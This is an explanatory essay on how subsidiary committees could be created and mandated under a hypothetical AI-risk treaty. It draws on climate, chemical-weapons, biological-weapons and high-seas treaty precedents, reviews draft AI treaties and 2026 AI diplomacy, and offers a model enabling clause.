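# Subsidiary committees under an AI-risk treaty: how they could be created, mandated and judged

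## What treaty committees do, and where AI treaties stand

A treaty's text seldom settles everything, so the states that join it keep meeting, usually every year or two, to check how it is working and decide what comes next. Between those meetings, smaller groups do the continuing work, such as studying a technical question or reading the reports that governments send in. International lawyers call these groups subsidiary bodies, and a committee is one with a defined subject.

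An AI-risk convention would be a treaty whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. None is in force. The Council of Europe has an AI convention, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The draft treaties on catastrophic risk have so far come from researchers.

If states concluded an AI-risk convention, they could set up committees under it on many subjects. A resilience committee would help societies prepare to withstand an AI-caused emergency and recover from it. A knowledge preservation committee would try to keep essential knowledge readable and usable after a catastrophe. A committee on space-based continuity would study how satellites, off-Earth archives or settlements could keep essential functions, or human life itself, going after a catastrophe on Earth. A capacity-building committee would help states acquire the skills,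 equipment and institutions they need to carry out the treaty and benefit from it. No government appears to have proposed this set of four, and no published draft treaty appears to contain it, so any mandate described for them is hypothetical. Committees are common under existing treaties, though, and some have decades of records.

### The parts of a treaty system

A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has accepted a treaty as binding. The parties together form the conference of the parties, the meeting that governs the treaty and takes decisions under it. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares the meetings and carries out the decisions but has no vote. Subsidiary bodies work under the conference and report to it. Some are open-ended, meaning that every party may send delegates. Others have a fixed number of members, whom the parties elect or appoint.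 The conference can abolish a body it created, but it cannot use an ordinary decision to abolish one created by the treaty itself.

Negotiators have built several environmental treaties in stages. They start with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions, and leave the detailed duties to later agreements, often protocols that bind only the states that join them. The best-known example is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. The United States joined the convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which richer countries accepted limits on their emissions. This method is attractive for AI because states can agree on institutions long before they agree on limits. Its weakness is that a state can take part in the institutions without ever accepting the limits.

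### How a request becomes a decision

The text of the climate convention creates two standing subsidiary bodies, both open to every party. The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice gives the conference information on scientific and technical matters, such as how to measure greenhouse gases. The Subsidiary Body for Implementation helps the conference judge how well the parties are carrying out the convention, and also deals with the secretariat's budget. Both bodies are made up of government delegates rather than independent scientists.

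Their work on agriculture shows how the conference delegates a task and acts on the result. In November 2017 the conference asked the two bodies to work on agriculture jointly. It named topics, including soil carbon and livestock, invited governments and observers to submit views by the end of March 2018, and asked for a report back at the 2020 conference. During 2018 the delegates agreed on a timetable of workshops. The secretariat organised the workshops and wrote a report on each, and delegates then negotiated over what should follow. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference by a year. In Glasgow in 2021 delegates still did not settle the follow-up, and they carried the item over. In Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2022 they agreed on a draft decision, which the conference adopted, giving the two bodies four more years of joint work.

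Sessions follow a fairly fixed routine. The chair opens the item in a full meeting and passes it to two delegates, by custom one from a richer country and one from a poorer country, who lead the talks on wording. Negotiators put square brackets around any words that someone rejects. Once they have removed all the brackets, the body adopts its conclusions and, if the conference has to act, attaches a draft decision. The conference usually adopts the draft without reopening it.

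The climate parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they work by consensus, which means a decision passes if no party formally objects. A single determined party can therefore hold up an item, and unfinished items automatically go onto the next agenda. The agriculture work took five years from request to decision. It produced workshops, reports and a further programme of work, but didn't require any government to change its country's farming practices. Governments might reasonably accept that pace for soil carbon, but it is a serious handicap for a technology like AI that changes within months.

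### Advice, review, money and binding decisions

Most open-ended treaty bodies, like these two, advise and review. They advise by telling the conference what the evidence supports or which options exist, and they review by comparing what governments have done with what they committed to do. In both cases, the conference makes the decisions.

Parties tend to give the separate job of administering money to a small board. The Adaptation Fund, which the climate parties set up under the Kyoto Protocol, has a 16-member board that decides which projects in poorer countries receive grants. A meeting of nearly two hundred delegations would struggle to decide on each project individually.

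Committees that take binding decisions are rarer still. One was the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee, whose ten members could suspend a country's right to trade emission allowances. In 2008 they suspended Greece's right because its system for counting emissions fell short of the rules. They could do so because the parties had already specified the power, the grounds for using it and the penalty.

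A committee under an AI-risk convention would therefore probably collect information, draft guidance, review national reports and recommend decisions. It could not order a company to switch off a model or a government to stockpile food unless the parties had expressly granted it that power, and states rarely grant such powers.

### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

At the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The nearest thing to a government proposal for an AI-risk convention came that week from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who told the assembly on 26 September that states should consider "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore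 proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, also reports that Balakrishnan saw a possible need for an international institution to set common technical standards, and that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework in his own speech. Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) covers a discussion in which Balakrishnan named the treaties on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples and rejected a halt to AI development. He offered the convention as an option to explore and did not present a draft.

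A month later his own prime minister sounded more cautious. On 28 October, Lawrence Wong advised other leaders against seeking an "elaborate new international architecture" from the outset. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, he wanted small cross-regional groups of interested countries to lead voluntary workstreams. He suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, as one place to begin. Treaty committees do much of the work Wong described, but he would have countries start it without a treaty. The two positions are compatible if the workstreams come first and a treaty later.

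Wong was speaking at a follow-up to September's other large initiative. On the 21st, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN's members to consider founding a new international body, which could write standards, make verification possible and convene states once a model's abilities pass an agreed threshold. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*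 (2026).

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the statement at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not, and that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. France endorsed it later. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* counts France among eleven further countries, while The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* counts nine. On either count, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had still not endorsed the statement at the end of October.

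France then led its own initiative. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants, most of them by video. The meeting ended with the signing of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six states that signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The US treasury secretary attended, but the United States is not on that list. The new element was that companies signed too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral did so, and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA responded that the text lacks teeth. ABC Color's *Macron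 reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes two further commitments that resemble committee work: a public repository for evaluation results that are not sensitive, and a study of whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

The United Nations has created two standing institutions for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The UN presented both in September 2025 (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released its preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). UN Secretary-General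 António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. The panel has since published shorter briefs, including one on the loss of human control over AI systems and one on capacity-building.

The panel and the Dialogue resemble parts of a treaty system, since the panel gives advice and the Dialogue brings participants together. But the Dialogue has no parties in the legal sense, and its participants take on no duties that a committee could review.

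Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. A year later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to compare methods for testing models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always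 take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the arrangements the two governments have made together include no other state.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, used it to ask member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency and independent oversight, but did not specify a framework convention, which the word "framework" might suggest. The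 organisers had not set out to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The hosts' closing text is a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Diplomacy was active at the end of November 2026, but no treaty was being negotiated. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the summer Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considered binding global frameworks essentially out of reach in the political climate at the time. The September statements have since weakened his case a little, because they show that a few dozen governments would consider a new institution. The statements leave open whether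 the states where the leading developers work would join one. Without those states, a conference of the parties could still run committees on recovery or training, but it would have little control over the source of the risk.

### Prevention and recovery

Nearly all of this diplomacy aims to prevent harm by testing models, reporting incidents and keeping systems under control. The four committees would work mostly on what to do when prevention fails. If AI agents knocked out a region's electricity, resilience work would limit the damage because hospitals would have generator fuel and engineers would have rehearsed a restart. If the damage were far worse and lasted for years, preserved knowledge would help survivors restore clean water or make medicines, and satellites might keep some communications alive. Capacity-building determines which countries can do any of this. Rich countries have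 about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited by Mediafax.

Some researchers question the value of this work. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, answered a survey on resilience in January 2026 by objecting to its premise. He thinks AI could be more likely than not to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct," Krueger (2026) wrote, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

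As a conditional, his sentence is hard to dispute, because an archive is worth nothing if nobody is left to read it. But many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI would leave survivors. Balakrishnan lists autonomous systems that escape control, malicious actors who use AI to make biological or other weapons, and political and economic upheaval. Upheaval would leave most people alive, and so would all but the very worst attacks with a pathogen. Even some losses of control could stop far short of extinction, and Krueger says that extinction is not guaranteed. If six in ten AI catastrophes would kill everyone, to use an invented figure, recovery work would still matter in the other four. Its expected value would fall by more than half, but a good deal would remain.

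The objection is harder to answer when it concerns delegates' time and attention. Sessions are short, and delegates who must reach consensus drift towards subjects that offend nobody. A conference could spend years on archives and training courses without agreeing on a single limit for frontier models, and governments could then cite the committees as proof that they were acting. Counting survivors does not answer this objection. Civil protection agencies, libraries and space agencies would do much of the recovery work, which would leave negotiators more time for limits on AI but would not stop governments from using the committees as an excuse.

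The objection also applies more to some of the four subjects than to others. Capacity-building helps prevention directly, because a country that can test models in its own languages may find dangers the developers missed. Resilience helps prevention in part, because a quick response can keep an incident from becoming a catastrophe. Knowledge preservation and space-based continuity help only after a disaster, so they depend most on the assumption that somebody survives it. None of the four does much against the slower path that Krueger also describes, in which people gradually lose control of their societies and no emergency triggers a response.

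How much priority recovery deserves then depends partly on whether a halt is achievable. Krueger wants a ban because he thinks no other measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it is too late for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. If he is right, prevention will have gaps, which makes it more valuable to prepare for any failure that leaves survivors.

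## The legal power to create a committee

Governments that want treaty committees to make these preparations must first decide how to create them. They can write a committee into the treaty, so that it exists from the day the treaty takes effect, or they can give the conference of the parties a general power to create committees later by decision. The parties to the climate convention have done both, and their experience gives a rough idea of each method's drawbacks.

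### Treaty text or later decision

The treaty text created the two standing climate bodies. A United Nations negotiating draft already stated that a body for implementation "is hereby established", so the conference had no say over whether the body would exist. The final text, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, lists five tasks for the scientific body, from assessing the state of knowledge to answering the conference's questions.

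The five headings were too general to serve as a work plan. Negotiators finished the convention in May 1992, but it took effect only in March 1994, after fifty states had ratified it (formally accepted it, often after a parliamentary vote). The conference first met a year later. A draft decision from that meeting (United Nations, 1995) broke the headings down into tasks such as summarising outside research. So even the bodies that the treaty itself created waited nearly three years for detailed instructions, and needed the conference's help to get them.

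In December 2010 the conference of the parties to the UN climate convention created a Technology Executive Committee by decision. No parliament had to approve it, and the committee first met nine months later. Those nine months don't include the time the treaty took to enter into force, before which the conference could not decide anything. Once a treaty is in force, this method saves time on every new committee the parties want.

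Creating a committee by protocol is usually the slowest route, because each state must then ratify the protocol as well, which in the United States can require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of how a framework convention on AI might work, notes that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The biodiversity convention's two best-known protocols took ten and twenty-one years. These figures overstate the delay caused by ratification, because they include years before negotiations on a protocol began. Paris took less than a year to go from adoption to entry into force, but Kyoto took more than seven, which would be too long to wait for a committee on AI emergencies.

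The slower methods make a committee somewhat more permanent, because removing a body from the treaty text takes an amendment, which usually needs ratification too. In practice, this advantage is smaller than it looks. Where a conference works by consensus, one party can block closing a committee just as it can block creating one. Parties that have lost interest in a treaty-established body can also leave it in the text and stop paying for its meetings.

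The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a useful compromise. Its text requires the conference to direct the organisation's head to set up a scientific advisory board, but leaves the details for later. *Subsidiary Bodies*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists four such bodies. The scientific board and a commission on confidentiality originate in the treaty. The conference added the board on education and outreach by decision in 2015, eighteen years after the treaty took effect, when members had come to think that teaching chemists about the ban deserved its own body.

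An AI-risk convention should probably establish in its text only the one or two bodies that every party already knows it will need, such as a scientific one, and leave the rest to later decisions by the conference. If negotiators fear that the conference would never create the others, the convention could list committees for its first meeting to consider. Villalobos and Maas suggest a similar list for protocols, which states would have to negotiate, perhaps by set deadlines. States that feel strongly about one subject can still insist that the text include a committee for it, as they did for capacity-building in the 2023 agreement on high-seas biodiversity.

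### Three enabling clauses

The general power to create committees comes from what lawyers call an enabling clause, which is rarely longer than a line. UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* allows the climate conference to establish the subsidiary bodies "deemed necessary for the implementation of the Convention". Article 23 of the biodiversity convention uses almost the same words, but adds that the bodies are "particularly to provide scientific and technical advice". The conference under the Chemical Weapons Convention can create any organs "it finds necessary for the exercise of its functions".

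All three clauses let the conference judge what is necessary, which gives it a good deal of freedom. The biodiversity clause indicates a preferred kind of body but allows others. In 2014 the biodiversity conference used it to create a Subsidiary Body on Implementation, which deals with how well governments carry out the convention.

The climate and biodiversity clauses allow only bodies that are necessary for implementing the convention, and the chemical weapons clause allows only those necessary for the conference's functions. Similar wording in an AI-risk convention could exclude some of the four committees. Suppose the convention consisted only of limits on training powerful models and rules for checking compliance. A capacity-building committee would fit, because poorer states would need help to carry out the checks. A resilience committee might fit. But a party could reasonably question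 whether an archive of medical knowledge or a reserve satellite network helps anyone implement a limit on training. Negotiators who want those committees should therefore include recovery from AI-caused disasters among the convention's aims.

### The Council of Europe's conference

The one AI treaty that states have negotiated has no clause allowing its conference of the parties to create committees. This is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, and it opened for signature in September 2024. Article 23 of the text, published that May (Council of Europe, 2024), requires the parties to consult periodically. They can discuss how the convention is working, recommend how to interpret it, exchange information and hold public hearings. To get expert help, the conference "may propose to the Committee of Ministers appropriate ways to engage relevant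 expertise".

The Committee of Ministers is the governing body of the Council of Europe, and only the Council's members vote there. Non-members such as Canada and Japan helped to negotiate the convention. If they become parties, they will have to contribute to the conference's costs, but they will have no vote when the ministers decide on its proposals. An amendment to give the conference more power would also need the ministers' approval, and then every party would have to accept it.

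The conference might get round this through its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. Those rules could provide for working groups. The Council of Europe's older convention on cybercrime also provides for consultation between the parties without mentioning subsidiary bodies, yet the parties' committee has set up several groups, including one in 2014 on how police can obtain evidence stored in the cloud. A working group on AI incidents would be a modest step by comparison. The four committees would be harder to justify, because the AI convention focuses on human rights, excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

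The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Meeting this low threshold would not make the convention worldwide. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, argues that its future value depends on whether states outside Europe ratify it and whether the follow-up arrangements widen participation. Article 23 contains little about those arrangements, so the rules of procedure matter a good deal.

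### When the treaty is silent

The cybercrime groups raise the general question of whether a conference can create a body when its treaty does not mention that power. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a partial answer in 1949, when it held that the UN has powers its Charter does not mention if they are essential to its duties. Five years later it applied this idea of implied powers to a subsidiary body, a tribunal that the General Assembly had created for disputes with UN staff. The court held that the Assembly had been entitled to create the tribunal and was bound by its awards.

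But an organisation's purposes limit its implied powers. In 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about whether states could lawfully use nuclear weapons. The judges reasoned that the organisation could study the weapons' effects on health, but that their legality was outside its functions. A conference that created a satellite committee under a treaty about training limits might face a similar argument.

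These cases were about full international organisations, and a conference of the parties often has no such status. In 2000, the international lawyers Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein argued that the conference set up by an environmental treaty, together with its secretariat and subsidiary bodies, forms an "autonomous institutional arrangement", which is less formal than an organisation but still distinct from its member states. If they are right, the law of international organisations applies to it, including implied powers. The rival view is that a conference is just a meeting of states, which can do together whatever they all agree to do.

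The two views usually agree on whether an advisory committee can be created. On the first, an institution can create one because it needs advice, and on the second, a group of states can create one because they all want it. The views differ when a party objects. On Churchill and Ulfstein's view, a conference with a voting rule could create the committee despite the objection. On the rival view, the other states could still set up a group among themselves, but they could hardly claim that it belonged to the treaty or charge the objecting state a share of its cost.

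Russia raised an objection of this kind at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. In June 2018 the OPCW's conference told its secretariat to start identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this task went beyond the organisation's powers and intruded on the Security Council's, and that only 82 of the 193 member states had voted for the decision (Orakhelashvili 2020).

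The last point is weak. Under the treaty, a decision on substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and only 24 states voted against. States that abstained or stayed away don't count. The argument about powers is more serious, because checking whether a chemical weapon was used is a different job from identifying who used it. The secretariat set up an investigation team anyway, and in 2020 the team attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, but the objection gave Russia and Syria a reason to reject the findings.

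### Whether decisions bind

The power to create a committee is separate from the power to impose duties on states. A state's parliament can usually read a treaty before the state ratifies it, but conference decisions do not go through this review. The objection from state consent is that if delegates could add duties by decision, governments would be bound by rules their legislatures had never seen.

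The objection has little force for most committees. A decision to set up an advisory body, like a decision on the budget or the agenda, concerns the running of the treaty system. It requires some money from the parties and some of their delegates' time, and a state that ratified an enabling clause agreed to that in advance. The objection becomes more serious when a committee takes action directed at a state.

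The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch, which suspended Greece's emissions trading in 2008, had a weaker legal basis than its record suggests. Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure "entailing binding consequences". The parties never brought such an amendment into force. They adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision in 2005, and lawyers have disagreed since about whether its penalties were strictly binding. Greece still accepted the suspension, corrected its emissions accounting and regained its trading rights within the year.

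Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer at the University of Toronto, had offered an explanation for this sort of behaviour in 2002, arguing that formal consent is only part of what makes states follow a rule. Governments often act on the detailed rules that conferences produce, even though these are not formally binding, because they took part in making them and regard the process as fair. Her account fits Greece quite well, but it is less reassuring for a treaty whose most important members might resent it. When Japan disputed the weight of resolutions from the International Whaling Commission, the International Court of Justice held in 2014 that resolutions Japan had not supported could not count as an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty.

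States that want quick, binding decisions can consent to them in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries can bind all parties. An AI-risk convention could use the same procedure to adjust, for example, a threshold on training compute. The recovery committees would have little need for such a power, because governments do not have to be compelled to accept a copy of an archive.

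### What the draft AI treaties allow

Researchers have published several drafts or outlines of a treaty on catastrophic AI risk, which differ widely in who could create a committee. Two come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, is part of the draft that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later version that the United States and China would lead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft that borrows some principles from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another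 2023 proposal. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is an outline written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

| Proposal | Organs | Power to create committees | Likeliest route to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Conference of all parties, 15-member council, secretariat | None stated; the conference can "determine overall policy" | Implied power, or an amendment |
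| Scher and colleagues | Council of the United States and China, technical body | No standing conference | Agreement between the two council members |
| Miotti | Yearly conference; parties must negotiate an agency | None stated; the conference reviews and discusses | Agreement among the parties, or the later agency |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Conference; five further bodies under a safety protocol | Left open | A protocol, which each state must join |

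The first MIRI version closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the same three organs under nearly the same names, but it omits the clause that lets the conference create subsidiary bodies. Its conference is also weaker than the OPCW's, which is the "principal and plenary organ" and appoints the Director-General. In the draft, the 15-member council appoints the Director-General. Each party has one vote in the conference, but the draft doesn't specify the majority needed for decisions, so it is unclear how many votes a new committee would need.

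An amendment could fill the gap. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all must then accept it. The process is easier if the council recommends the amendment, which then passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Because silence counts as agreement, states that are slow to respond don't hold up the amendment, though a single hostile state can still block it.

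Scher and colleagues say they dropped the conference because the agreement can respond faster when fewer parties are needed to change it. Every active decision of their council needs consensus, which at the start means the United States and China. The council can invite other states into its discussions, but it chooses which ones. Amendments also need only the council's consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and the other parties get a review conference every three years. This makes sense for halting dangerous training runs, since those two countries have most of the leading developers, but it suits recovery work badly. The countries with the weakest hospitals and power grids could get a resilience committee on the agenda only by persuading the United States or China to win the other's agreement.

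Both MIRI versions do offer one quick option, a technical division, which the Director-General can set up and disband without asking the parties. A division consists of staff, so governments would not negotiate in it or regard its advice as their own. That may not matter for some tasks. Keeping copies of essential manuals readable, for example, is mostly technical work, and a small staff unit might do it better than a committee of diplomats.

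The yearly conference in Miotti's draft treaty can discuss "other matters pertaining to global security threats" from AI, so delegates could raise any of the four subjects. But they would have no secretariat to follow up, because the draft leaves all institutional arrangements to an agency that the parties promise to negotiate. The draft's article on emergency plans covers stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model, but not resilience measures such as what a hospital should do when the power fails.

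Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that states may need other bodies besides a conference, but suggest leaving them to protocols so that governments can agree on the convention quickly. That concern is fair, but it doesn't apply to an enabling clause, which commits nobody to any particular committee. Without the clause, a capacity-building committee might have to wait for a protocol on access and skills, which they list as a possibility, and states outside that protocol might have no seat on the committee. Villalobos and Maas come closer to the enabling-clause approach. They propose that, if states cannot agree on detailed arrangements for checking compliance, the convention should set up basic ones that the conference can develop without a protocol.

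None of these texts names any of the four committees. The closest matches are partial ones, namely voluntary contributions for capacity-building in the first MIRI version and "adequate emergency response measures" among the subjects that Villalobos and Maas would include. MIRI expects a halt to give the world time to build resilience into critical infrastructure, but its draft doesn't assign that work to any organ. These omissions are understandable in treaties about prevention, but anyone who wanted the four committees would have to add either the committees themselves or a clause broad enough to permit them.

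### How one objection stops a committee

A clear legal power is of little use if the parties cannot agree to exercise it. The parties to the UN climate convention have been trying to agree on a voting rule since their first conference in 1995. At every session they apply their draft rules of procedure except Rule 42, which covers voting. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed an amendment to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort. It was not adopted, because the states that benefit from a veto could also block the proposal to remove it.

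The Technology Executive Committee exists partly because a chair was willing to apply the consensus rule loosely. The committee was part of a package in Cancún in 2010, along with an Adaptation Committee and the Green Climate Fund. Bolivia objected, but Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the package adopted. The other delegations supported her, and all three bodies went on to operate.

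A chair can't rely on this, however. It worked in Cancún because Bolivia was nearly alone and lacked the means to retaliate. When the president of the 2012 conference in Doha pushed a decision through over Russia's objection, Russia retaliated the following June. Together with Belarus and Ukraine, it blocked the Subsidiary Body for Implementation from adopting its agenda, and the body lost its entire two-week session. If the objector under an AI-risk convention were the United States or China, a chair would probably not try to overrule it.

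The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons, has no enabling clause and no permanent organisation, only conferences that review it every few years. Even so, in 2006 its parties set up a small support unit in Geneva, initially with three staff, by a simple decision of the review conference. Either implied powers or plain agreement among the parties would explain their power to do this, and nobody has needed to decide which it was.

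At the review conference in December 2022, all the parties agreed in principle to set up two standing mechanisms. One would support cooperation and assistance between countries in the peaceful use of biology, and the other would review scientific developments and advise the parties. Both sound much like the advisory committees that other treaties have had for decades. The conference gave a working group until the end of 2025 to make recommendations, and hoped it would finish in 2023. In December 2024 the group ended its fifth session without agreement on a package that would have created both mechanisms, so neither existed yet.

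Part of the trouble was that the two were proposed together. Many poorer countries cared most about cooperation, and many richer ones about scientific advice, so each side had a reason to insist on both. The working group was also discussing verification, which has divided the parties since the United States rejected a draft protocol on it in 2001. Under an AI-risk convention, poorer states could easily make capacity-building a condition for accepting stricter inspections, and an unrelated dispute could then delay a harmless committee for years. Proposing the committees one at a time would reduce that risk, but it would also take away leverage that poorer states may need.

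### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, which no government or published draft has proposed:

> The Conference of the Parties may establish, alter and close any subsidiary body it considers necessary to achieve the objectives of this Convention, including recovery from harm caused by artificial intelligence. If the Parties do not reach consensus within 24 hours after a Party asks for a vote, the Conference shall decide by a two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting. A subsidiary body may advise, review and recommend, but may impose a duty on a Party only where this Convention expressly allows it. A decision taken by vote may not increase any Party's compulsory contribution.

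The words "establish, alter and close" avoid later argument about whether the power to create a committee includes the power to change or end it. "As it considers necessary" lets the conference judge whether a committee is needed, as the existing clauses do. The words about objectives and recovery are included because of the four committees. They would make it much harder for a party to claim that an archive or a satellite reserve has nothing to do with the treaty.

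The 24-hour pause and the two-thirds majority come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The pause gives delegates a last chance to compromise, and the vote prevents a single state from delaying a committee for years. However, the majority could create a committee that the leading AI powers then ignore. That would be tolerable for knowledge preservation, because other countries can store and copy an archive by themselves, but a resilience committee that depended on early warnings from American and Chinese developers would lose much of its value.

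The sentence on duties answers the objection from state consent and should also avoid repeating the uncertainty over Kyoto's penalties. The last sentence applies the same principle to money. A government that loses the vote does not have to pay extra for a committee it opposed, which gives it less reason to fight the proposal or leave the treaty. However, supporters must then fund the committee through voluntary contributions or cuts elsewhere in the budget, and a committee with few rich supporters might formally exist but lack the money to operate.

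## Writing the terms of reference

A conference that created a committee under such a clause would still have to write the committee's terms of reference, the document that sets its tasks, members, decision rule, funding, reporting dates and duration. Delegates can spend longer on this document than on deciding to create the committee, because states that all want scientific advice may disagree about whose scientists should give it.

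The fullest recent example comes from the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which took effect on 17 January 2026 and covers the parts of the ocean that no country controls.

### Five committees for the high seas

The agreement creates five committees but leaves their terms of reference to the first conference of the parties. A preparatory commission of governments held three sessions between April 2025 and April 2026 to draft them. Before the second session, the commission's co-chairs collected the delegations' suggestions in a table, the United Nations' *Matrix on the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The suggested committee sizes varied a good deal.

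| Committee | Main work | Number of members suggested by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and Benefit-Sharing | Sharing the gains from marine genetic material, which companies may use in medicines | 15, fixed by the agreement |
| Capacity-Building and Transfer of Marine Technology | Skills and equipment for poorer states | 10 to 22 |
| Finance | Finding and raising money | 13 |
| Implementation and Compliance | How well parties carry out the agreement | 13 to 24 |
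| Scientific and Technical Body | Advice on protected areas and environmental assessments | 15 to 36, or one from every state |

In April 2026 the commission approved a single draft for all five, with disputed passages still in brackets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The first conference will run from 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York (La Nación's *Reunión global para discutir protección de los océanos fija fechas y temas*). Until then, every seat and term of office in the draft is only a proposal.

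### Purpose, tasks and powers

Terms of reference usually open by stating the committee's purpose. The high-seas delegates argued over whether the committees should support the "implementation" of the agreement or the "attainment of the objectives". Implementation is narrower, because it ties a committee to duties the parties have already accepted. Many delegates wanted both, but the draft mentions only implementation. For an AI committee on recovery, the wider wording would be safer, for the same reason as in the enabling clause.

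The tasks can form a closed list or an open one. A closed list stops a committee from adding to its own tasks, but the conference has to rewrite it whenever the subject changes. The high-seas draft combines the two. Its committees carry out the functions in the agreement and any others that the conference gives them. Adam McCarthy, one of the commission's co-chairs, warned delegates against micromanaging the committees, which should be free to plan their own work. A similar mix of fixed and open tasks would suit AI, where a list of risks from one year might look dated by the next.

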